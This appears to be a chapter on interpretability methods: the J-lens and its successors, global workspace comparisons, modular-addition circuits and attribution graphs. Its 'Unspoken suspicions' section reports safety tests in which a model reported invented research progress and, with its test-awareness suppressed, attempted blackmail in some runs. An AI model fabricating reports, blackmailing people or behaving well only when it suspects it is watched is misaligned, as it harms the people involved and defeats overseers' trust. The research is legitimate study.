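$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\bigr),$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling before the unembedding. The method works to some extent because what an early layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

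But the logit lens assumes that a direction has the same meaning in every layer. If a model's stream had only two numbers, layer 20 might represent "spider" as (0, 1), and later layers might convert this to (1, 0). If the unembedding translates (1, 0) as "spider" and (0, 1) as "blue", the logit lens would read "blue" at layer 20, although the model represents "spider" there.

The tuned lens tries to correct for such changes. Researchers train a linear map for each layer to match the model's final prediction. But a map trained this way learns to guess the answer from whatever clues are available. On a question that a model answers by going from "Mars" to "red", the tuned lens read "red" starting about 38% of the way through the network and ranked "Mars" lower. Researchers who want to find the intermediate step need a different method.

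### From a small change to a list of words

Wes Gurnee, who also led the line-break study, and other researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It starts from a small change. Suppose someone adds a small vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The later layers carry the change forward, and the final stream shifts at position $t$ and possibly at every later position $t'$. If $\delta$ is small enough, the shift is roughly proportional to it:

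$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta.$$

The fraction stands for a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how much the $i$th number of the final stream changes per unit of change in the $j$th number at layer $\ell$.

The Jacobian is different for every prompt, so the researchers averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. If $G_{p,t,t'}$ is the Jacobian for prompt $p$ and positions $t$ and $t'$, the average is

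$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\;t,\;t' \ge t}{\mathrm{mean}}\; G_{p,t,t'}.$$

This gives one fixed matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the unembedding as usual:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr).$$

If $J_\ell$ left every vector unchanged, the J-lens would be the same as the logit lens. In the two-number example, $J_\ell$ swaps the two numbers, so (0, 1) becomes (1, 0) and the lens correctly outputs "spider". Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens vector for one token, which is a direction at layer $\ell$.

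Averaging over many prompts helps separate what an activation represents from how the model uses it in a particular prompt. For example, strengthening the representation of "spider" in a question about legs might raise the score of "eight" by 0.9 and that of "spider" by only 0.1. In a question about thread, it might raise "silk" by 0.8 and "spider" by 0.2, and in a list of animals it might raise only "spider", by 0.9. The average increases are 0.4 for "spider", 0.3 for "eight" and 0.27 for "silk". Over a thousand varied prompts, the effects specific to one question shrink further, leaving the model's general tendency to say "spider".

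The average also covers later positions, because a model often retrieves information before it needs it. Anthropic collected outside experts' reviews of the study in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One reviewer, Neel Nanda, gives the example of a model that retrieves "basketball" as soon as it reads "Michael Jordan". That word is unlikely to come next but may well come up later. Nanda points out that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position do only slightly better than the logit lens in the study's tests.

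For these tests, the researchers wrote six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found the steps more reliably than the other two lenses on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step factual questions. A J-lens computed from as few as ten prompts beat both. But the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, and the tuned lens was the best. The researchers consider this an advantage because the directions that best predict an answer may not be the ones the model uses to compute it.

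### The capital of the country that makes champagne

Nanda's review includes a discussion of the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". If the model answers in two steps, first working out "France" and then "Paris", a researcher would expect the J-lens to show "France" in the middle layers and "Paris" later. She has to intervene to learn whether the answer depends on "France".

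The intervention in the Anthropic study swaps two J-lens vectors. Take the vectors for France and Italy and write them side by side as a matrix $V$. The activation has a coordinate along each, for example $c = (5, 1)$. The researcher exchanges the coordinates and leaves the rest of the activation as it was:

$$h' = h + V\bigl((1,5)-(5,1)\bigr) = h - 4\,v_{\text{France}} + 4\,v_{\text{Italy}}.$$

If the top answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the swapped vectors affect the answer, but this could happen even if the model never takes two steps. Nanda describes a model with a general direction for Frenchness, which gives "France" when combined with a direction for countries and "Paris" when combined with a direction for capital cities. The word "champagne" activates the Frenchness direction, the word "capital" activates the capital-city direction, and the model adds the two. Replacing the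 vector for "France" with the one for "Italy" would then replace Frenchness with Italianness and produce "Rome", although "France" was never an intermediate step.

Timing can help distinguish the two explanations. If the model just adds directions, swapping Paris for Rome should work in the same layers as swapping France for Italy. If it takes two steps, there should be a range of layers where only the country swap works, because the model has not yet computed the capital. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, swaps of intermediate steps took effect about 17 percent earlier than swaps of answers (the median over many such questions), which supports the two-step explanation.

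When Nanda's team repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, with simply related pairs like France and Paris. A two-part question therefore doesn't guarantee a two-step computation, and the same prompt may lead to different computations in different models.

### Rhymes, sums and two-step questions

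In the real experiment with the spider prompt, as in the invented example at the beginning, the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, and swapping it for "ant" changed the top answer from "8" to "6". On 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate word for a randomly chosen one of the same kind produced the answer that matched the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

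Many different computations can use the same vector. The researchers replaced the vector for France with the one for China in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and each time the model gave the right answer for China. Across 16 such tasks, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens readout. The model may represent small numbers in directions that the lens misses, or handle them in some other way.

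The J-lens also showed planning. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the planned rhyme affects the words before it.

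For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. All three numbers rose in the rankings together through the early middle layers. They separated about 71% of the way through the network, where 21 reached first place. The number 42 followed about 8 percentage points later, and 49 came first only in the final layers. Patching experiments found that each number mattered in these same layers. Nanda found this order particularly convincing, but he noted that the researchers had sampled only some of the layers, so the steps may overlap more than they appear to in the graph.

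These swaps used vectors from the J-lens, so they cannot show whether swapping the rest of the activation would have worked just as well. The researchers therefore built a separate vector for each intermediate step by averaging activations over prompts that imply it in different ways. They split this vector into a part that a few J-lens vectors can reproduce, typically 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the small part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions, and swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%. Swapping the remainder worked in only 6% when the researchers also held the J-lens part at its original value, so that later layers could not restore the concept there.

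### What works without these representations

The researchers define J-space as the set of activations that can be made by combining a small number of J-lens vectors, usually up to 25. The J-space part of the model's activations never accounted for more than 10% of their variance. To learn what the model needs this part for, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for tokens the model was about to output, since removing those would damage any answer.

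Sonnet 4.5 performed about as well as before at judging whether a sentence is grammatical, classifying its sentiment, finding an answer in a passage and answering multiple-choice questions. But when the intervention covered the widest range of layers, its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. It also did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at translating, summarising, completing analogies and writing sonnets. Its performance on arithmetic word problems fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the text held the intermediate results.

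Performance on multiple-choice questions about facts held up when the J-space was removed, but performance on open trivia questions did not. The researchers describe the first kind of task as automatic and the second as flexible, but they have no way to predict whether a new task will need the J-space.

In some of their other experiments, the researchers varied only the task. Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage while they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout for both tasks, so its presence does not mean the model is using it.

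Line length gave a similar result. Like Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4.5 tracks line length to decide where to break a line. While it did so, no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties had no effect on the line break. When the researchers asked the model how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65. Someone inspecting the J-space during ordinary writing would have missed a variable that the model was using.

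### Before and after post-training

Companies first train a language model to predict text and then train it further to behave as an assistant. The base model from the first stage already has a J-space, but the second stage, post-training, changes what appears there.

One experiment, like the emotion study, varied the dose of Tylenol in a user's message, which also said the pain was gone. While the post-trained model was processing the message, the J-lens showed "safe" for the normal dose and "unsafe" and "dangerous" for the overdose. For the base model, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels" at both doses. The researchers also tried nine prompts in which a user mentions a death while asking a practical question. Both models replied with sympathy, but words such as "sorry" and "grief" appeared much more strongly in the post-trained model before the reply began.

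Some of the new content seems to concern the assistant's own behaviour. When the researchers made the post-trained model begin its answer with an option it had previously rejected, "BUT" appeared prominently in the readout. The model still argued for that option in 88% of cases. In another experiment, they told both models not to think about something while copying a sentence. The forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial for both. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials for the post-trained model and 17% for the base model, and "damn" appeared in 82% and 30% respectively. The post-trained model may have detected its failure, but the researchers note that the instruction itself could also have prompted these words.

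### Unspoken suspicions

Reading what a model represents but does not say could help people investigate its behaviour. In a safety test, Opus 4.5 searched for interpretability research and received fabricated results alleging misconduct at Anthropic. It ignored them and reported invented research progress instead. The J-lens readout contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it reads. Nanda wrote that he would not have thought of this explanation.

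He was less convinced by an experiment that used the blackmail test described earlier. Sonnet 4.5 attempted no blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. They concluded that its awareness of the test had been one reason for its good behaviour.

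Nanda points out that removing these vectors may only stop the model from writing sentences such as "this is a test". When the model writes such a sentence early in its reasoning, the sentence becomes part of its input and affects everything it writes afterwards. Blocking the sentence could therefore change the behaviour even if the underlying belief stayed the same. He still expects some real effect, since the blackmail rate was zero even in the runs where the unmodified model did not mention a test. But he trusts experiments that measure a single answer more than those that sample long texts.

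### Shared variables and the global workspace

The experiments support the narrow claim that models store some intermediate results in a shared format that many later computations can use. Both the France swaps and the model's weights are evidence for this. In the middle layers, MLPs amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but did not preferentially amplify the directions that individual neurons write to.

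*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also compares these representations to the workspace in global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that makes it available to all of them. The theory concerns conscious access, meaning that a person can report information and reason with it. The Anthropic researchers take no position on the separate question of whether being in that state also feels like something.

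Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop a neuron-based version of the theory, called the result a landmark in consciousness research. They propose that a conscious machine must be able to make selected information available for flexible use and must monitor itself. They think the J-space meets the first criterion and see early signs of the second in the post-trained model.

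But their first draft listed missing evidence. In the brain, a stimulus that is just strong enough either enters the workspace fully or fades away. The Anthropic team then tested for a similar effect by mixing the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

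Dehaene and colleagues also objected that 25 active concepts are far more than the three or four items that human working memory can usually hold. Later experiments with word lists suggest that the two numbers count different things. When the model read unrelated words, only about six were present in the readout at once, and one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared in the readout after the first few, including ones it had not yet reached, so the many vectors seem to represent a single idea, "animals".

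Another difference is that activity in the brain circulates and can sustain itself, whereas information in a transformer passes through the layers once per token. A transformer can also retrieve information from any earlier position, so its workspace does not have to maintain that information over time. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, which makes a human-like sense of self unlikely. In a third review, Patrick Butlin and other researchers who study AI consciousness called the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models to come from mechanistic interpretability so far, but they remain very uncertain whether such models have experiences.

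Nanda accepts the narrow claim and gives no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain. He distinguishes "variable interpretability" from "algorithm interpretability" and puts the J-lens in the first category. In the arithmetic example, the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 in order but not how the model adds 4 and 17. Finding that out would take methods that trace the parts of the computation, such as attribution graphs.

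His team may have found a partial exception. Qwen's vocabulary contains single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and these appeared in the readout after puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Steering against them made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun. The tokens might therefore represent a step the model is about to carry out, but the team has not ruled out that they only indicate confusion or that the steering disrupted the model.

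### Replications and improved lenses

Using Qwen, Nanda's team reproduced several of the findings, including those on translation and recognising misspelled words. The team's experiments on rhymes and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the setup or because Qwen is a weaker model.

In a separate test on GPT-2, the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token in all 11 layers tested in the small version and in 22 of 23 in the medium one. This is not surprising, since it was also the worst predictor in Sonnet 4.5. It also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further on, which is a more serious problem because its average over later positions should help there. Using five times as much text to compute the lens made little difference. But neither measure tested whether the lens could find an unspoken intermediate step, and the logit lens is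 known to work unusually well on GPT-2. The result is a good reason not to assume that the J-lens works on every model, but it does not contradict the swaps in Claude.

Two later versions address the noisy readouts in early layers. *R-Lens* keeps the method but changes how errors spread when derivatives are calculated backwards through the network. It reports clearer early readouts and some relevant concepts that the J-lens misses.

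In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, from a project led by Kola Ayonrinde. The original average gives every position the same weight, including positions with very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian $J_{\ell,c}$ for each cluster $c$, and combines them with learned weights $w_c$:

$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_c w_c\, J_{\ell,c}.$$

In practice the weights mostly discard the bad clusters. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens's change and filters out words that appear without good reason. In Anthropic's tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than either of the other two.

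### Describing activations in sentences

All these lenses can name only concepts that are single tokens. In the blackmail test, the J-lens showed "black" rather than "blackmail". It also does not show how the words are related, so a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show that the spider has eight legs.

The Anthropic team tried to get around the first problem with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that would naturally continue with that word, and the researchers derived a direction from the model's average activation at the end of those passages. When they swapped the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* changed from "Russian" to "German". But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate steps,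 and researchers have to choose its words in advance.

Other methods train a language model to describe activations in free text. Activation oracles, which appeared in December 2025, answer questions about an activation. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from May 2026, are the paired models mentioned earlier. One model describes an activation, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description. The oracle lens, which the Anthropic team tested on Haiku 4.5, combines ideas from these methods with the template lens.

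| Method | Input | How researchers build it | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens | An activation | Average the Jacobians, with no training | Ranked single tokens |
| Activation oracle | An activation and a question | Train a model on questions with known answers | An answer in words |
| Natural language autoencoder | An activation | Train the describing and rebuilding models together | A free description |
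| Oracle lens | An activation | Train the rebuilding model first, then freeze it and train the describing model | A list of short phrases |

Sentences are easier to understand than lists of tokens, but a fluent sentence can be false. An activation oracle asked which animal an activation represents might name a plausible one even if the activation has nothing to do with animals. An autoencoder's descriptions can be false for a different reason, which is that its training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than true descriptions. Suppose the first model writes "a worried nurse" whenever the activation represents a bug in a program. If the second model learns to rebuild the activation from that phrase, both get a high reward for a false description.

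The oracle lens makes such private codes less likely because its rebuilding model learns beforehand to turn phrases into template directions and cannot adapt to the describing model afterwards. In the blackmail test, it produced phrases such as "personal leverage over him", which are much easier to interpret than "black". But its descriptions accounted for 31% of the variance in the activations (after a standard rescaling), considerably less than natural language autoencoders achieve. The researchers suggest that it may capture mainly what is in the workspace, while an autoencoder is meant to describe the whole activation.

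Anthropic also gave these tools to an AI agent that investigates other models' behaviour. According to Nanda, the J-lens did somewhat better than sparse autoencoders and, in some settings, as well as natural language autoencoders, which are more expensive to train. It did much worse on unexpected language switching and on reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. He suggests single words may be too ambiguous to identify reward hacking, since "reward" can mean many things. He also cautions that the answers counted as correct may be wrong, because confidence in them depends partly on trusting the autoencoders.

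## Working out the algorithm behind a behaviour

The J-lens showed Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 21, 42 and 49 in turn as it worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, but not how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21. An algorithmic finding identifies the operation that turns one variable into the next and the parts of the network that carry it out, so researchers can use it to predict what will happen when they change one of those parts or give the network an input nobody has tried. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers have come closest to doing this in very small networks.

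### A network that adds on a circle

Adding modulo 113 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned to do this for the numbers 0 to 112. The network had four attention heads and 512 neurons. Its prompts had the form "a b =", and it was trained on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number was a separate token, so the input did not indicate that 5 comes after 4.

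The trained network places the numbers on circles. Its embeddings contain, for a few values of $k$, the coordinates

$$(\cos w_k a,\ \sin w_k a), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}.$$

The frequency $k$ is the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 goes round the circle. Adding $b$ to $a$ then means turning the point for $a$ by the angle for $b$. If $\theta_a = w_k a$ and $\theta_b = w_k b$ are the two angles, the attention heads and the MLP do this with two identities from school trigonometry:

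$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b,$$

$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \sin\theta_a \cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a \sin\theta_b.$$

Finally, the output weights compare the resulting point with the point for every possible answer $c$:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos w_k(a+b-c).$$

The constants $\alpha_k$ set how much each frequency contributes. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so every term peaks at the right answer.

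The same method works on an ordinary clock, with modulus 12 and $k = 1$. To add 10 and 3, we take their angles, 300° and 90°, which have coordinates (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). The identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is the point at 30°, or one o'clock. The answer 1 scores 1, the answer 2 scores 0.87, and the answer 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

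With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency separates the answers poorly. If $k = 1$, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. The network in the study used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the waves reinforce each other at the right answer, which scores 5, and mostly cancel elsewhere. An answer that is off by one scores about −2, and the best wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores 2.6.

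### Evidence from the weights and from ablations

The first clue was that activations throughout the network rose and fell regularly as $a$ or $b$ increased. Nanda and colleagues then checked each step of the proposed algorithm against the weights. The matrix from the neurons to the output scores should have only ten important directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. An approximation built from those ten directions left out less than 0.55% of the matrix, measured by its overall size. Along these directions, the neurons' activations should follow the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$, and these curves accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance. The formula for the output scores accounted for 95% of the variance across all 1.4 million scores, one for every combination of $a$, $b$ and $c$.

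A formula can fit well and still miss something the network depends on. The researchers therefore replaced parts of the network with the formulas and measured the loss, which is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple combinations of waves raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores clearly raised the loss. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced it by 70%, so the part that the algorithm leaves out was slightly harmful. When the researchers deleted the ten directions from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random among 113 answers (4.73).

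### Watching the algorithm form

This network is an example of grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and much later suddenly starts to answer new questions correctly. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100%. Judging by accuracy alone, an observer would have thought the network learned to add at that moment.

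Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in earlier copies of the network. They calculated a "restricted loss" using only the five frequencies to see how well the unfinished algorithm would do alone. They also removed those frequencies and calculated an "excluded loss" on the training pairs to see how well the network would do without the algorithm.

For the first 1,400 passes, the excluded loss fell with the ordinary training loss because the network was memorising answers without using the waves. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall as the network replaced memorised answers with the algorithm, while the ordinary losses barely changed. Accuracy jumped between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the network lost the rest of the memorised solution. Weight decay, a rule that constantly shrinks all weights during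 training, favours the algorithm because the algorithm solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does. In networks trained without weight decay or a similar restraint, accuracy never jumped.

These measures require knowing the five frequencies, which the researchers could identify only from the finished network. The measures also don't predict when the jump will happen.

### The clock and the pizza

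Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether every network learns this algorithm, which they call the Clock. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and fixed the attention in some of them so that both numbers always received the same weight. The Clock multiplies coordinates of $a$ by coordinates of $b$, which attention does well. A network with fixed attention must rely mostly on addition and the simple nonlinear function in its neurons.

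Those networks also put the numbers on circles, but their outputs fitted a different algorithm, the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the points for $a$ and $b$. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it falls in. The resulting score for one frequency is

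$$\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w_k(a+b-c).$$

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which shrinks as the two numbers move towards opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the right answer would get these scores:

| Sum | Right answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
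| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The Pizza should therefore make errors on such pairs that the Clock would not. Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping one circle at a time. A network with fixed attention then got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between $a$ and $b$. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. With three circles, the network's accuracy rose to 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

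When the researchers mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention grew. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% of the four-layer ones passed a strict test for circles in the embeddings. Many networks therefore used some third arrangement that the researchers did not work out.

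Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. They downloaded two of the original trained networks and examined what enters the neurons. In both, a neuron's input was close to a sum of two waves with the same shift $\phi$. If $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are again the angles of the two numbers, then

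$$\cos(\theta_a+\phi)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi) = \cos\phi\,(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b) - \sin\phi\,(\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b).$$

The right-hand side depends only on the sum of the two points, which is twice their midpoint, so even the neurons of the supposed Clock network start from the midpoint, as in the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the same pattern in hundreds of circuits and conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one description for all these networks, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

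Zhong and colleagues classified networks mainly by their output scores, which do differ, while the later work describes an earlier step. The later work also casts doubt on the first explanation's claim that the attention heads had already begun to multiply the waves. The circles, the five frequencies and the formula for the scores are well established, but the steps between them are less certain, even in the network that researchers have studied most thoroughly.

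The basic approach has carried over to other tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same waves and identities in an image generator that learned to add pictures of numbers. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a network that learned to multiply also adds on circles. Multiplication had seemed to require a messier method, with every frequency in use at once, because the analysis listed the numbers in their usual order. When the numbers are listed as successive powers of one number, only a few frequencies remain, and multiplying two numbers means adding their places in the list. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Here 2 is in second place and 6 is in third, and their product, 12, leaves a remainder of 5, which is in fifth place.

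### How to build an attribution graph

No single formula describes what a large language model does, and it has too many parts to examine one by one. Early searches for circuits used whole attention heads as the parts. In 2022, for example, researchers identified the heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Others later automated the search by removing the connections that the answer didn't depend on. But one head can do several jobs, and circuits made of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead can have thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges.

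In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that traces a single answer to a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin by training a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts what an MLP will output from what enters it. Each feature reads the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

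$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $a^{\ell}$ lists the strengths of the features at layer $\ell$, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the prediction for that layer's MLP output. Replacing every MLP with these predictions gives a "replacement model" made of features that people can label. This model only approximates the original. In tests on a small model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original for half of a set of moderately difficult prompts.

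For the prompt under study, they correct this in two ways. They copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed, and wherever a prediction is wrong they add the missing amount as an error term. The output then matches the original exactly, and each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, from the embeddings and from error terms. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

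$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the paths between them. Suppose that a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.6 to a "Texas" feature, a "state" feature has a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.3, and an error term adds 0.5. The input to "Texas" is 2.4 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 3.5, and more than two thirds of it comes from "Dallas".

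The nodes of the attribution graph are features, tokens, error terms and possible outputs, and the edges are these contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. An algorithm removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then label the remaining features and group those with similar roles by hand.

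A finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether other features and the answer change as the graph predicts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph matched the measured effect of removing the first fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72 (1 would mean identical rankings). The replacement also responded much like the original one layer after a change, but the differences grew with every further layer, so long chains of steps need more checking than short ones.

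### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for saying the name of a capital, raise the score of "Austin".

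When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for "capital", the features for saying a capital weakened and the Texas features hardly changed. The Texas features therefore depend on "Dallas" and not on the request for a capital. The researchers also swapped Texas for another state, using features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento", but this swap alone could not have shown what the Texas features depend on.

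The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin. The two-step route and this shortcut operated at the same time, so the answer can't be attributed to reasoning or memory alone. Lindsey and colleagues found several such parallel routes for nearly every prompt they studied.

### Choosing the rhyme first

Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

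The J-lens later revealed similar planning in Sonnet 4.5, but the graph also shows how the plan shapes the line. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which led to the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose wording that could end in "habit". Steering affected the rhyme only when they applied it at the line break. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the plan in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some words.

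### Adding 36 and 59

The graph for "calc: 36+59=" shows several calculations running side by side. One route estimates that the sum is near 92, using features for numbers of roughly the right size. Another adds only the last digits, a form of addition modulo 10, though the model seems to look the result up in a memorised table. In this route, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to features for sums ending in 5. Together, the two routes give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

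Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such a table. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above zero. Suppose that a single feature detected sums of 5, so it was active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. If $f(x, y)$ is its total input for the numbers $x$ and $y$, then

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4),$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. Both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too, and the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can recognise a sum in one step, so the model first has to recognise particular pairs.

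Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98. The new last digit is the last digit of 9 + 9, and the tens digit, which comes from the other route, stayed the same. This fits the proposed algorithm, but suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92. The experiment is stronger evidence that the two routes are separate than it is for the details of either one.

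The researchers then asked the model how it had reached its answer, and it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers found nothing like it in the graph, even when they computed one for a prompt phrased as a question. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

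The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no sums, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the model uses the feature to predict it. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Testing the model on arithmetic problems would not have revealed this use of the feature, which is strong evidence that the feature represents a general operation.

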